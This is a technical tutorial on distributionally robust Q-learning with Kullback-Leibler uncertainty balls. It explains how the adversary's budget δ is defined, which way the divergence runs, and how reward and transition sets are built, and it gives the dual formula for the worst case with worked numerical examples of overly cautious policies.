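# Distributionally robust Q-learning with KL balls: how the adversary's budget works, why a large one makes policies too cautious, and how to choose it

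## What robust Q-learning is and what the adversary's budget means

Distributionally robust Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method for training an agent to act in an environment that isn't known exactly. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Ordinary methods train the agent for one environment, usually a simulator or a model fitted to past data. The robust method trains it for the worst environment in a set around that model, and the number δ sets the size of the set. The agent can fail if δ is too small and the real environment differs from the model, but a δ that is too large makes it give up good outcomes to guard against very unlikely harms.

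### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An agent that earned 1 at every step forever would collect a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is roughly how far ahead the agent plans, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that most solution algorithms take longer as the effective horizon grows.

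A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To find a good one, it helps to have the Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Anyone who has the correct Q-function can read the best policy off it, by taking in each state the action with the highest Q. The Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

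Q(s, a) = E[r] + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the best action in the next state. A designer who knows all the probabilities can solve this equation by starting with any table of values and repeatedly using the equation to update it.

Q-learning does the same job from samples. Each time the agent takes a in s and sees a reward r and a next state s′, it moves the table entry a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

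Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has value 8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The bracket is then 8.2, and the entry rises to 5.32. A single sample is noisy, but the average of the bracket over many samples equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With step sizes α that shrink at a suitable rate, the table therefore converges to the true Q-function of the environment that supplied the samples, though this guarantee doesn't extend to any other environment.

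### Why a policy fails when its model is wrong

*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) starts from the problem that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, whose estimates are far from accurate in many practical problems. Wiesemann's talk *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. A policy computed on a fine model with 50,625 states kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run. The time fell to 2.45 seconds with a coarser model of 10,000 states, and to 4.68 seconds with errors in the estimated transitions. Robust policies raised both figures to about 15.8 seconds, roughly half the fine model's result, since robustness limits the damage from a wrong model but does not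 supply the missing information.

Optimisation makes the errors worse. A planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, and overestimated actions are more likely to come out highest. If ten actions are equally good and their estimated values are noisy, the chosen action will nearly always look better than it is. Ou and Bi (2024) describe this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of the field, and add that in a sequential problem the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period.

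A model can be wrong for two reasons, which need different treatment. Sampling error is the gap between the estimated model and the environment that produced the data. If an action fails 10% of the time, a hundred trials estimate that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and ten thousand trials reduce the error to 0.3. Environment shift is the gap between the environment that produced the data and the one the policy will meet. If the failure rate at deployment is 20%, ten thousand trials under the old conditions will still give an estimate close to 10%.

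*Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) mainly addresses the second problem. Its examples include a recommendation engine that learns from users in one market and then serves another, a walking robot that meets slightly different terrain, and simulators that leave out part of the real system. More samples from such a simulator do not correct the error, so it behaves like a shift when choosing δ. The distinction matters because an allowance for sampling error should shrink as data accumulate, while an allowance for shift need not.

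### KL divergence, the ball and the adversary

The agent should prepare for environments close to the estimated one, and the designer measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P0 is a distribution in the estimated model, also called the nominal model, and P is an alternative, then KL(P‖P0) is the average of log(P/P0) under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Let the nominal model give an action a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, and let the alternative be 80% and 20%. The divergence is

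0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.044 nats.

If the alternative is 70% and 30%, the same calculation gives 0.154 nats. Exchanging P and P0 gives 0.116 nats, because the divergence is not symmetric. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The KL ball of radius δ around a distribution P0 is the set of all distributions P with KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ. Liu and colleagues put one such ball around the next-state distribution of every state-action pair and another around its reward distribution. An imagined adversary then picks the distribution in each ball that is worst for the agent, so the radius is the adversary's budget. In *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) describe a game in which the agent chooses a policy, the adversary observes it and responds within the permitted set, and δ is "the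 power of this adversary".

The robust Q-function is the value of each action when the adversary chooses the environment and the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum inside each expectation's place:

Q(s, a) = min over reward distributions ν in the ball of E_ν[r] + γ × min over next-state distributions P in the ball of E_P[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The budget can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the action above leads to a state worth 10 on success and 0 on failure, while a second action always leads to a state worth 7.5. Neither gives an immediate reward, and the discount applies equally to both, so it can be left out. Under the nominal model, the risky action is worth 9 and the agent takes it. A budget of 0.044 lets the adversary raise the failure probability to 20%, which lowers the value to 8, and the agent still takes it. A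 budget of 0.154 lowers the value to 7, so the agent chooses the safe action. The choice flips at a budget of about 0.092, where the failure probability reaches 25%. The adversary cannot lower the safe action's value at any budget, because a KL ball allows only outcomes that have some probability under the nominal model.

### Rectangular sets and why the equation has one solution

The robust equation treats each state-action pair separately, which is valid only if the adversary's choices are also separate. A set of environments is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary may choose the distribution for each state-action pair independently of its choices for other pairs. Giving each pair its own ball, with no shared limit, produces such a set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes rectangularity as a form of independence in which a choice the adversary makes now does not limit its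 choices later. The worst case over an entire future then splits into a worst case for the next step and a worst case for everything after it, so the agent can work backwards one step at a time, as in an ordinary MDP.

The adversary's problem can't be split state by state when states share parameters. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a single unknown probability p governs the transitions out of two states. The worst case is p = 1 when starting from the first state and p = 0 when starting from the second. Since p can take only one value, minimising separately in each state would model an adversary stronger than the real one. In general, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy over a non-rectangular set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

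In the intermediate case, an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions within a state may share a limit. This adversary is weaker, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, say that the resulting policies typically perform better. However, the optimal policies may all be randomised. Ou and Bi explain the difference by noting that an (s,a)-rectangular adversary sees the agent's action before responding, while an s-rectangular adversary must commit first, so the agent can gain by being unpredictable. According to Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément and co-workers showed in 2024 that these two structures are essentially the only ones that allow a general step-by-step solution without further restrictions on the rewards.

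Rectangularity makes the robust equation the right one to solve. A separate, short argument, given by Iyengar for rectangular sets in general and by Liu and colleagues for KL balls, shows that the equation has exactly one solution. We put two candidate tables, Q1 and Q2, whose entries differ by at most d, through the right-hand side of the equation. The reward terms are the same and cancel. We then evaluate both tables under the next-state distribution that is worst for Q2. The two averages differ by at most d, and the true worst case for Q1 is no higher than its average here. So the new Q1 exceeds the new Q2 by at most γd, and swapping the tables gives the same bound in the other direction.

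Each pass therefore shrinks the gap between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size, which makes the update a γ-contraction. At γ = 0.9, 44 passes leave less than 1% of the original gap. Two different solutions cannot exist, because a pass would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. This argument doesn't depend on the budget δ, so even a badly chosen δ gives a well-defined robust Q-function, and a sound algorithm will converge to it. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the budget was sensible.

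### Where the method came from

Ou and Bi trace robust MDPs back to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. Most early models put linear constraints on the transition probabilities, which made the problems computationally demanding and often described statistical uncertainty poorly, leading to over-cautious policies. The modern form dates from 2005, when Nilim and El Ghaoui published their article and Iyengar's technical report appeared in a journal as *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005). Both used sets based on KL divergence. Finding the worst case in such a set reduces to a search over a single number, so Nilim and El Ghaoui could conclude in a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

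Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) tied the set more closely to data. They use an observed history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1−β, then compute the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With confidence of at least 1−β, the policy does at least as well as its computed worst case. This method addresses sampling error but assumes that the environment stays the same.

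All of these methods work from an explicit model, as did the robust learning algorithms of the following years, which estimated the MDP and then planned on it. Liu and colleagues produced the first model-free version, which updates a Q-table directly from simulator samples. The inner minimum made this difficult, because a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of an average but not of a worst case. Their main technical step was an unbiased estimator for the worst case. They tested the algorithm on a store that holds at most 10 units and faces uniformly random demand. Ordinary Q-learning restocked to 8 units whenever 2 or fewer remained, while the robust policy with δ = 1 restocked to 7 whenever 4 or fewer remained. The robust policy did better in the worst cases they tried, where demand was concentrated around 5 to 7 units.

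With a budget of zero, the ball contains only the nominal model, and the method is ordinary Q-learning, with the same fragility. As the budget grows, the agent is protected against more environments but performs worse in the likely ones. Even δ = 1, which may look small, lets the adversary raise a 10% chance of failure to about 69%. At δ = ln 10, or about 2.3, the adversary can make failure certain, so a larger budget changes nothing for this action. An agent trained with a budget that large everywhere plans as if the worst outcome the nominal model allows will happen at every step, however improbable it is. Liu and colleagues treat δ as fixed in advance, so the designer has to choose a value between these extremes.

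## Defining the KL ball around estimated transitions and rewards

The meaning of δ depends on what the ball is centered on and on the direction of the KL divergence. Even if two agents both train at δ = 0.1, one agent's adversary can include accidents that never occurred in the data, while the other's cannot at any budget.

### Estimating the nominal model

For each state-action pair, the usual nominal model is a table of observed frequencies. If the agent tried an action 100 times in some state and it succeeded 90 times, the nominal distribution is 90% success and 10% failure. Iyengar derives these frequencies as the maximum likelihood estimate, the distribution that makes the recorded transitions most probable. The derivation assumes that the transition probabilities stayed constant during data collection. If the designer pools records from two versions of a machine, the table averages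 the two and may not match either version.

For rewards, too, the designer should record how often each value followed each state-action pair, not just the average.

An agent that learns from a simulator also has a nominal model, even if nobody writes it down as a table. Liu and colleagues draw fresh samples at every update, so their ball is centred on the simulator's own distribution. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, draw a fixed number of samples for each state-action pair and centre the ball on the resulting frequencies. These frequencies can miss rare outcomes that the simulator can produce. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 draws and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300.

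### Which way the divergence runs

Most work on robust Q-learning and related methods uses the ball KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ. Liu and colleagues used it in 2022. *DR-SAC* (2025), which extends the method to neural networks, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) also use it. If P gives any probability to an outcome that has none under P0, the ratio P/P0 is infinite and so is the divergence. The adversary can therefore reweight the outcomes in the nominal model but cannot add new ones.

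Suppose the action with 90 successes and 10 failures also wrecks the machine 1% of the time, but none of the 100 trials included a wreck. Success is worth 10, failure 0 and a wreck −1,000, so the action's true expected value is about −1.1. At δ = 0.1 the adversary can raise the failure probability to about 26%, which gives a robust value of 7.4. A budget large enough to make failure certain lowers the value only to 0, because failure is the worst outcome in the data. The true distribution lies outside the ball even at δ = 1,000. With any budget below 0.092, the agent will still prefer this action to the safe one worth 7.5.

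Exchanging the arguments removes the restriction. KL(P0‖P) is the average of log(P0/P) under P0, and outcomes that P0 rules out carry no weight in that average. Let the adversary move a total probability m to unseen outcomes and shrink all the observed ones by the factor 1 − m. The ratio P0/P is then 1/(1 − m) for every observed outcome, so

KL(P0‖P) = −log(1 − m), and the most the adversary can move is m = 1 − e^(−δ).

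At δ = 0.1 this is about 0.095. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this version the likelihood model because, after n observations, the ball contains exactly those distributions under which the data are at least e^(−nδ) times as probable as under the best-fitting one. With 100 trials and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 1 in 22,000, which is also the chance of seeing no wrecks in 100 trials if the true wreck rate were 9.5%. So a budget of 0.1 is very large if its only purpose is to allow for sampling error in 100 trials.

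The adversary will put all of the probability it moves on the worst available state. In the example, the reversed ball at δ = 0.1 lowers the action's value to about −87, while its true value is −1.1. Love and Bayraksan's *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs* shows the same effect in a small problem about building generating capacity, where five scenarios had one observation each and the costliest scenario had none. At a budget chosen for roughly 95% confidence, the worst-case distribution under the reversed divergence gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 63%.

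The two directions also differ in whether the adversary can remove an observed outcome. Under KL(P‖P0), it can reduce the outcome's probability to zero if the budget is large enough, which is how it makes failure certain. Under KL(P0‖P), doing so would make the divergence infinite, so some chance of success remains at every budget. Love and Bayraksan call adding an outcome "popping" and removing one "suppressing". They suggest a divergence that cannot pop if the scenarios come strictly from observation and there is little theory about the problem. A divergence that can pop becomes attractive if experts have added scenarios of interest that nobody has yet observed. They also suggest avoiding divergences that suppress when the observed data are of high quality. This advice concerns one-off planning problems, but it also applies to a single state-action pair, where an engineer who can name a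 hazard missing from the logs acts as the expert.

Liu and colleagues say they picked KL divergence because it is common and easy to analyse. The common choice of KL(P‖P0) doesn't rest on evidence that real environments shift that way. The order of the arguments is easy to get wrong when taking a formula from the literature, because some papers use the name "Kullback-Leibler" for the reversed version. Love and Bayraksan list three earlier examples. A reversed ball can include unseen outcomes, but not every definition allows this. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes out both orders but restricts its reversed ball to outcomes with positive nominal probability.

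### Filling in zero counts

A designer who wants to keep KL(P‖P0) can instead adjust the nominal model so that every next state has positive probability. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) assumes this, as do Nilim and El Ghaoui for the reference distribution when they use this direction. Raw counts rarely meet this condition, but smoothing ensures it by adding a small number, called a pseudo-count, to every count before dividing. The Dirichlet prior over transition probabilities in Nilim and El Ghaoui's second model has the same effect, because its parameters act as extra observations.

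In the example, adding one to each of the three counts gives 91 successes, 11 failures and 1 wreck out of 103. The nominal wreck probability is then just under 1%, and a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary raise it to about 8%. With a pseudo-count of 0.1, the nominal probability falls to 0.1%, but the adversary can still raise it to almost 4%. Making the pseudo-count ten times smaller therefore only roughly halves the worst-case probability.

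The list of states that receive a pseudo-count matters more. If the table has 1,000 states and the designer adds one to each after 100 trials, about 91% of the nominal probability sits on states that never followed the action, and most of those transitions may be physically impossible. The agent may then be planning with a badly wrong model even before the adversary changes any probabilities. It is better to list the states that could follow each action and smooth only over those. If nobody can write such a list, the designer should accept that the ball cannot protect against transitions missing from the data, however large δ is.

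### What a reward ball covers

*Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) follows Liu and colleagues in giving the rewards their own ball with the same δ. This ball guards against errors in the reward only if the nominal reward is random.

Suppose the designer enters a fixed reward of 9 for some action, so the nominal reward distribution gives 9 a probability of 1. Any other distribution must give some probability to a number that has zero nominal probability, which makes the divergence infinite. The ball therefore contains only the nominal distribution, whatever δ is.

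This matters for estimated rewards. If an action paid 10 in 90% of trials and 0 in the rest, keeping both outcomes gives a robust reward of 7 at δ = 0.154, while storing only the average gives 9 at every budget. *DR-SAC* keeps the reward function fixed and perturbs only the transitions, on the grounds that the analysis for rewards is similar. Fixing the reward is reasonable when it is a known price or a rule of the game. But a deterministic reward function that engineers guessed or fitted to human ratings can be badly wrong, and neither keeping it fixed nor putting a KL ball around it protects against that error.

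A reward ball can also give too much protection, because its effect depends on how much the reward varies between trials. If the nominal reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a budget of δ lets the adversary lower its mean by up to σ√(2δ), or about 0.45σ at δ = 0.1. The adversary can therefore lower the mean of a highly variable reward a lot, even if a million trials have established that mean, but it cannot lower a constant reward at all, even if the designer has misjudged it. If the reward function itself is uncertain, the designer can set a range of plausible values for each reward and use the worst, or make the nominal reward a distribution over those values, which the adversary can then reweight. Grand-Clément models uncertain rewards separately from uncertain transitions before combining the two.

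### When one cause drives both the reward and the next state

Separate balls let the adversary choose the reward distribution and the next-state distribution independently. In many problems a single random event determines both, and the adversary can then combine two shifts that could never happen together.

For example, a shop opens with 10 units in stock and faces demand of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Each unsold unit costs 1 to store. If demand is 0, the shop pays 10 today and opens tomorrow with full stock. If demand is 10, it pays nothing today but opens tomorrow empty, which costs it 10 more in the future than opening full. The total is 10 either way, so no change in the demand distribution can hurt the shop. But with separate KL balls for rewards and transitions, each with δ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of zero demand to 72% when it sets today's cost and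 the probability of high demand to 72% when it sets tomorrow's stock. The robust cost is then 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4. At δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, it reaches 20, because the agent plans for zero demand in today's cost and demand of 10 in tomorrow's stock, which can't both happen on the same day.

The inventory problem Liu and colleagues used to test their algorithm has this structure, because one random demand determines both the day's cost and the next day's stock.

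The usual remedy is to let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, and to keep only the ball around the transitions. Iyengar writes the reward as r(s, a, s′) and notes that it can then count as certain without loss of generality. The adversary can still lower the expected reward, but only by making bad next states more likely. Li and colleagues use the same form for an inventory problem in which unmet orders carry over as negative stock, so the next day's stock reveals exactly what demand was. In Liu and colleagues' shop, unmet demand is simply lost. An empty shelf doesn't show how many customers left without buying, and the penalty depends on that number, so r(s, a, s′) isn't enough. The designer can then place a single ball around the joint distribution of reward and next state:

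Q(s, a) = min over P with KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ of E_P[ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here P and P0 are distributions over pairs (r, s′), which the logs already contain. If the joint distribution shifts by at most δ, the reward and next-state distributions each shift by at most δ, so at the same budget the joint ball is never more pessimistic than separate balls. The gap remains even when reward and next state are independent, because their divergences then add. Two separate balls of radius 0.1 allow a combined shift of 0.2, so switching to a joint ball of radius 0.1 cuts the adversary's budget by up to half.

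### One budget for every pair, or a different one for each

Liu and colleagues use the same radius δ for every state-action pair, while Iyengar makes each pair's radius inversely proportional to the number of times it appears in the data. If an action with 20 trials had a radius of 0.1, one with 2,000 trials would have a radius of 0.001. If both actions failed 10% of the time, the adversary could raise the first failure rate to 26% but the second only to about 11%. The agent will therefore tend to avoid actions with little data, as a designer worried about sampling error would want. The discussion of sampling error gives the numerical rule for setting these radii.

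More data do not reduce environment shift, so scaling δ by visit counts makes no sense for it. The designer has more reason to vary δ with what is likely to change, so that an action on a wet floor gets a larger ball than one that only flips a switch. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) uses a fixed radius and describes it as a parameter of the model, without claiming that a ball around the data contains the true distribution. This is an honest way to use a single δ, but it gives up any guarantee about the real environment.

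State-action pairs with no data have no observed frequencies on which to centre a ball. The simplest option is to forbid those actions or give them the lowest value in the table. Smoothing over every state and applying the same δ as for other pairs would treat a distribution based on no data as if it had been measured.

The designer must also choose between (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. Li and colleagues object that, in an inventory problem, an (s,a)-rectangular adversary can choose low demand when the shop orders a lot and high demand when the shop orders little. In the shop above, it could set the probability of zero demand to 72% after a large order and 28% after no order, even though customers don't know what the shop ordered. They therefore recommend s-rectangular sets.

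The set that Li and colleagues then analyse only partly answers their own objection. It limits the sum of the divergences over all actions to the number of actions times δ, but it doesn't force the demand distribution to be the same for every action. The adversary can still pair large orders with low demand, though the divergence each pairing requires now counts toward a shared limit. To rule the pairing out, the designer would have to put the ball around the demand distribution and compute the transitions for every order from the same shifted distribution.

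The shared limit can also let the adversary change one action far more than δ suggests. With ten actions and δ = 0.1, the KL divergences may sum to 1. If the policy always takes the same action, the adversary can use the whole budget on that action and reach the 69% failure rate that δ = 1 allows. The agent can protect itself by randomising its actions, which forces the adversary to spread the budget across them. Ho and colleagues write the shared limit as a single number that doesn't grow with the number of actions, so a value of 0.1 in their notation is ten times stricter in this case. They also give algorithms that compute the worst case for such sets, with KL balls in either direction, using only a logarithmic factor more computation than an ordinary update. The (s,a)-rectangular set is still simpler for an agent that learns a table Q(s, a) from samples, because the worst case for each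 entry doesn't depend on how often the policy takes the other actions.

### How KL compares with other sets

Other measures of closeness change which outcomes the adversary can reach. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and P0, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. The chi-square divergence sums the squared differences after dividing each by the corresponding probability under P0 or, in another version, under P. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, so the designer must first define a distance between states. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that total variation and Wasserstein balls of any positive radius can contain distributions that put probability outside the nominal support, so it analyses them separately from KL balls.

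The last column of the table shows how far the adversary can raise a 10% failure probability with a radius of 0.1.

| Set | Can add unseen outcomes | Can remove observed outcomes | Computing the worst case | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖P0) | No | Yes | Search over one number | 26% |
| KL(P0‖P) | Yes | No | Search over one number | 28% |
| Chi-square, divided by P0 | No | Yes | Sort the values | 20% |
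| Chi-square, divided by P | Yes | No | Search over two numbers | 23% |
| Total variation | Yes | Yes | Sort the values | 20% |
| Wasserstein | Yes | Yes | Convex program | 20%, if the states are 1 apart |

Total variation is the easiest to explain to someone outside the field, since a radius of 0.1 means that the adversary may move a tenth of the probability to any state. It has much the same drawback as the reversed KL ball, because that probability can go to the worst state in the whole table. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines a simpler contamination set, in which the nominal model holds with probability 1 − δ and an arbitrary distribution replaces it with probability δ. The worst case is then (1 − δ) times the nominal average plus δ times the lowest value of any state. This set suits a designer who wants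 a fixed allowance for the unknown and can accept a uniform penalty.

Wasserstein sets make the most sense when states are physical quantities. If the logs contain demands of 5 and 7, a demand of 6 is far more plausible than one of 60. A KL ball around the logged frequencies excludes both because neither was logged. A total variation ball allows both, and shifting probability to either uses the same amount of the adversary's budget. In a Wasserstein ball, shifting probability to 6 uses much less of the budget than shifting it to 60. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how the Wasserstein worst case reduces to a finite convex program when the nominal distribution has finitely many outcomes. Solving that program still takes more work per update than the search over one number that a KL ball requires. KL(P‖P0) is practical for Q-learning because its worst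 case depends only on averages under the nominal model, which a simulator can supply sample by sample.

A radius chosen for one kind of uncertainty set can't be reused for another without adjustment. Iyengar shows that the chi-square ball with P0 in the denominator lies inside the KL(P‖P0) ball of the same radius, so replacing the KL ball with it weakens the adversary. Every distribution with KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ is also within a total variation distance of √(δ/2) from P0, so the KL ball of radius 0.1 fits inside a total variation ball of radius about 0.22, which also includes outcomes that the KL ball excludes. This bound is for divergences in nats. The constant in Iyengar's version has an extra factor of ln 2, which is correct only for bits and, with nats, gives a set too small to contain the KL ball. Some authors also define total variation without the factor of one half, which changes the 20%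 in the table to 15%.

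## The worst case in a single update and how it changes with the budget

At every update, the adversary must find the distribution in the KL ball that gives the next state the lowest average value. Let V(s′) stand for max_b Q(s′, b), the value of the best action in the next state. If 1,000 states can follow an action, the adversary has 1,000 probabilities to choose. Nilim and El Ghaoui had already reduced this to a search over one number. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the version that robust Q-learning uses, which also covers continuous distributions:

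min over P with KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ of E_P[V] = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E0[exp(−V/β)] − βδ }

E0 is the average under the nominal model. At β = 0, the bracket stands for its limit, the lowest value with positive nominal probability. The right-hand side is the dual of the adversary's problem.

### Where the formula comes from

Hu and Hong write the problem in terms of costs, which the adversary raises, and solve it by differentiating with respect to the whole ratio P/P0. A shorter argument gives the same result. Instead of capping the divergence at δ, charge the adversary a price β for every nat it uses, so that it minimises E_P[V] + β KL(P‖P0). Then define a reweighted version of the nominal model:

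Pβ(s′) = P0(s′) exp(−V(s′)/β) / E0[exp(−V/β)]

Taking the logarithm of P/Pβ, averaging under P and multiplying by β gives, for every P,

E_P[V] + β KL(P‖P0) = β KL(P‖Pβ) − β log E0[exp(−V/β)].

A divergence is never negative, so the left side is lowest at P = Pβ, where it equals −β log E0[exp(−V/β)]. Any P in the ball has a divergence of at most δ, so its average E_P[V] is at least −β log E0[exp(−V/β)] − βδ. Every β therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. If some β makes the divergence of Pβ exactly δ, then Pβ lies in the ball and reaches the bound, so it is the worst-case model. If no β does, the adversary has enough budget to make the worst next state certain.

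The worst-case model multiplies each next state's nominal probability by exp(−V/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This shifts probability from high-value states to low-value ones. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the probabilities barely change, while a small β moves most of the probability to the lowest-value states.

### One gamble at different budgets

In the earlier example, the action's next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its average value is 9. At δ = 0.1, the best β is about 8.8, which gives the good state a factor of exp(−10/8.8) ≈ 0.321 and the bad state a factor of 1. The weights are then 0.9 × 0.321 ≈ 0.289 and 0.1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the bad state's probability from 0.1 to 0.257, so the robust value is 0.743 × 10 = 7.43.

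| Budget δ | Best β | Probability of the bad state | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.100 | 9.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.7 | 0.145 | 8.55 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 0.257 | 7.43 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.495 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.689 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.951 | 0.49 |
| log 10 ≈ 2.30 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent can also choose a sure 6, it will do so once δ exceeds about 0.31, because the worst-case probability of the bad state is then over 40%. Above about 1.76, that probability is over 90% and the agent prefers even a sure 1. An agent with δ = 2 would therefore take a sure 1 over a gamble worth 9 on average. This is sensible only if the designer believes that a failure rate estimated at 10% could turn out to be 95%.

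β is easy to find because the divergence of the reweighted model rises steadily as β falls, unless all the values are equal (Lam, 2013, *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*). A program can try a β, compute the divergence, and lower β if the divergence is below δ or raise β if it is above. If the values lie between 0 and V_max, the search can stop at V_max/δ, since any larger β gives a negative result, which is worse than the result at β = 0. When rewards are at most 1, V_max is at most 1/(1−γ), so β never needs to exceed 1/(δ(1−γ)), which is 1,000 at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses a limit of this kind.

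A program can also maximise the bracket directly over β. In the example at δ = 0.1, β = 5 gives 7.03, β = 10 gives 7.41 and β = 20 gives 6.74, while the maximum is 7.43. Since every β gives a lower bound on the maximum, an inaccurate search can only make the agent more cautious than δ requires. If an agent seems too cautious, the search is worth checking before lowering the budget.

The best β is also the rate at which the robust value falls as the budget δ grows. The value falls fastest when the budget is small. Raising δ by 0.01 lowers the value by about 0.09 at δ = 0.1, and by more than twice as much at δ = 0.01, where β is 23.7.

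In the full update, Liu and colleagues run two searches for each state-action pair, one over a number α for the reward ball and one over β for the next state:

Q(s, a) = max over α ≥ 0 of { −α log E0[exp(−r/α)] − αδ } + γ max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E0[exp(−max_b Q(s′, b)/β)] − βδ }

If one KL ball surrounds the joint distribution of the reward and next state, the update needs only one search, with r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) replacing V.

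### One extreme outcome can take most of the budget

The size of the loss doesn't affect the probabilities in the table, because with only two values the adversary can only shift probability from the better one to the worse one. If the bad state were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the best β would be 101 times larger, but the adversary would still raise the bad state's probability to 0.257 at δ = 0.1.

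With three or more possible values, the sizes of the losses determine which bad outcomes the adversary makes more likely. Suppose the earlier machine's nominal model now includes its 1% chance of a wreck worth −1,000. At δ = 0.1, the best β is about 467. The values of success and ordinary failure differ by far less than β, so the factors that multiply their probabilities differ by only about 2%. The adversary raises the probability of a wreck from 1% to 8%, while the probability of an ordinary failure falls slightly, from 10% to about 9.5%. The action's value drops from −1.1 to about −72.

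A designer who adds a very large penalty for one outcome therefore changes what the budget protects against. An agent trained against this adversary would get almost no protection against a rise in ordinary failures, even if that is the most likely change at deployment. If the penalty is only a rough way to mark an outcome as one to avoid, the designer should test how the policy changes with the size of the penalty, since different penalties can produce very different policies at the same δ.

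### Why a small budget penalises variance

When δ is small, the best β is large, and exp(−V/β) is close to 1 − V/β. Reweighting by this factor lowers the mean by about Var(V)/β and produces a divergence of about Var(V)/(2β²), where the variance is taken under the nominal model. Setting that divergence equal to δ gives β ≈ √(Var(V)/(2δ)), so

robust value ≈ mean − √(2δ · variance).

In the example the standard deviation is 3. The approximation gives 8.58 at δ = 0.01, close to the exact 8.55. At δ = 0.1 it gives 7.66 instead of 7.43, and at δ = 1 it gives 4.76 instead of 3.11.

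The penalty grows with the square root of the budget, so halving the penalty requires cutting the budget to a quarter. Even at δ = 0.001, the gamble's penalty is about 0.13. A designer who finds an agent too cautious at δ = 0.1 and tries 0.05 will see less change than expected.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use this approximation in the robust Bellman equation for an agent with known rewards. Each Q-table entry becomes the reward plus γ times the mean of the next value, minus γ√(2δ) times its standard deviation. They prove that the solution differs from the exact robust Q-function by at most γδ/(1−γ) times the spread of the approximate table (its highest entry minus its lowest). The proof requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) < 1, which at γ = 0.9 limits δ to about 0.006. They regard this as a worst-case condition and report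 that the results often hold at much larger budgets. But at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1 the error bound would be 90% of the spread, so a designer using the approximation there should check it against the exact update.

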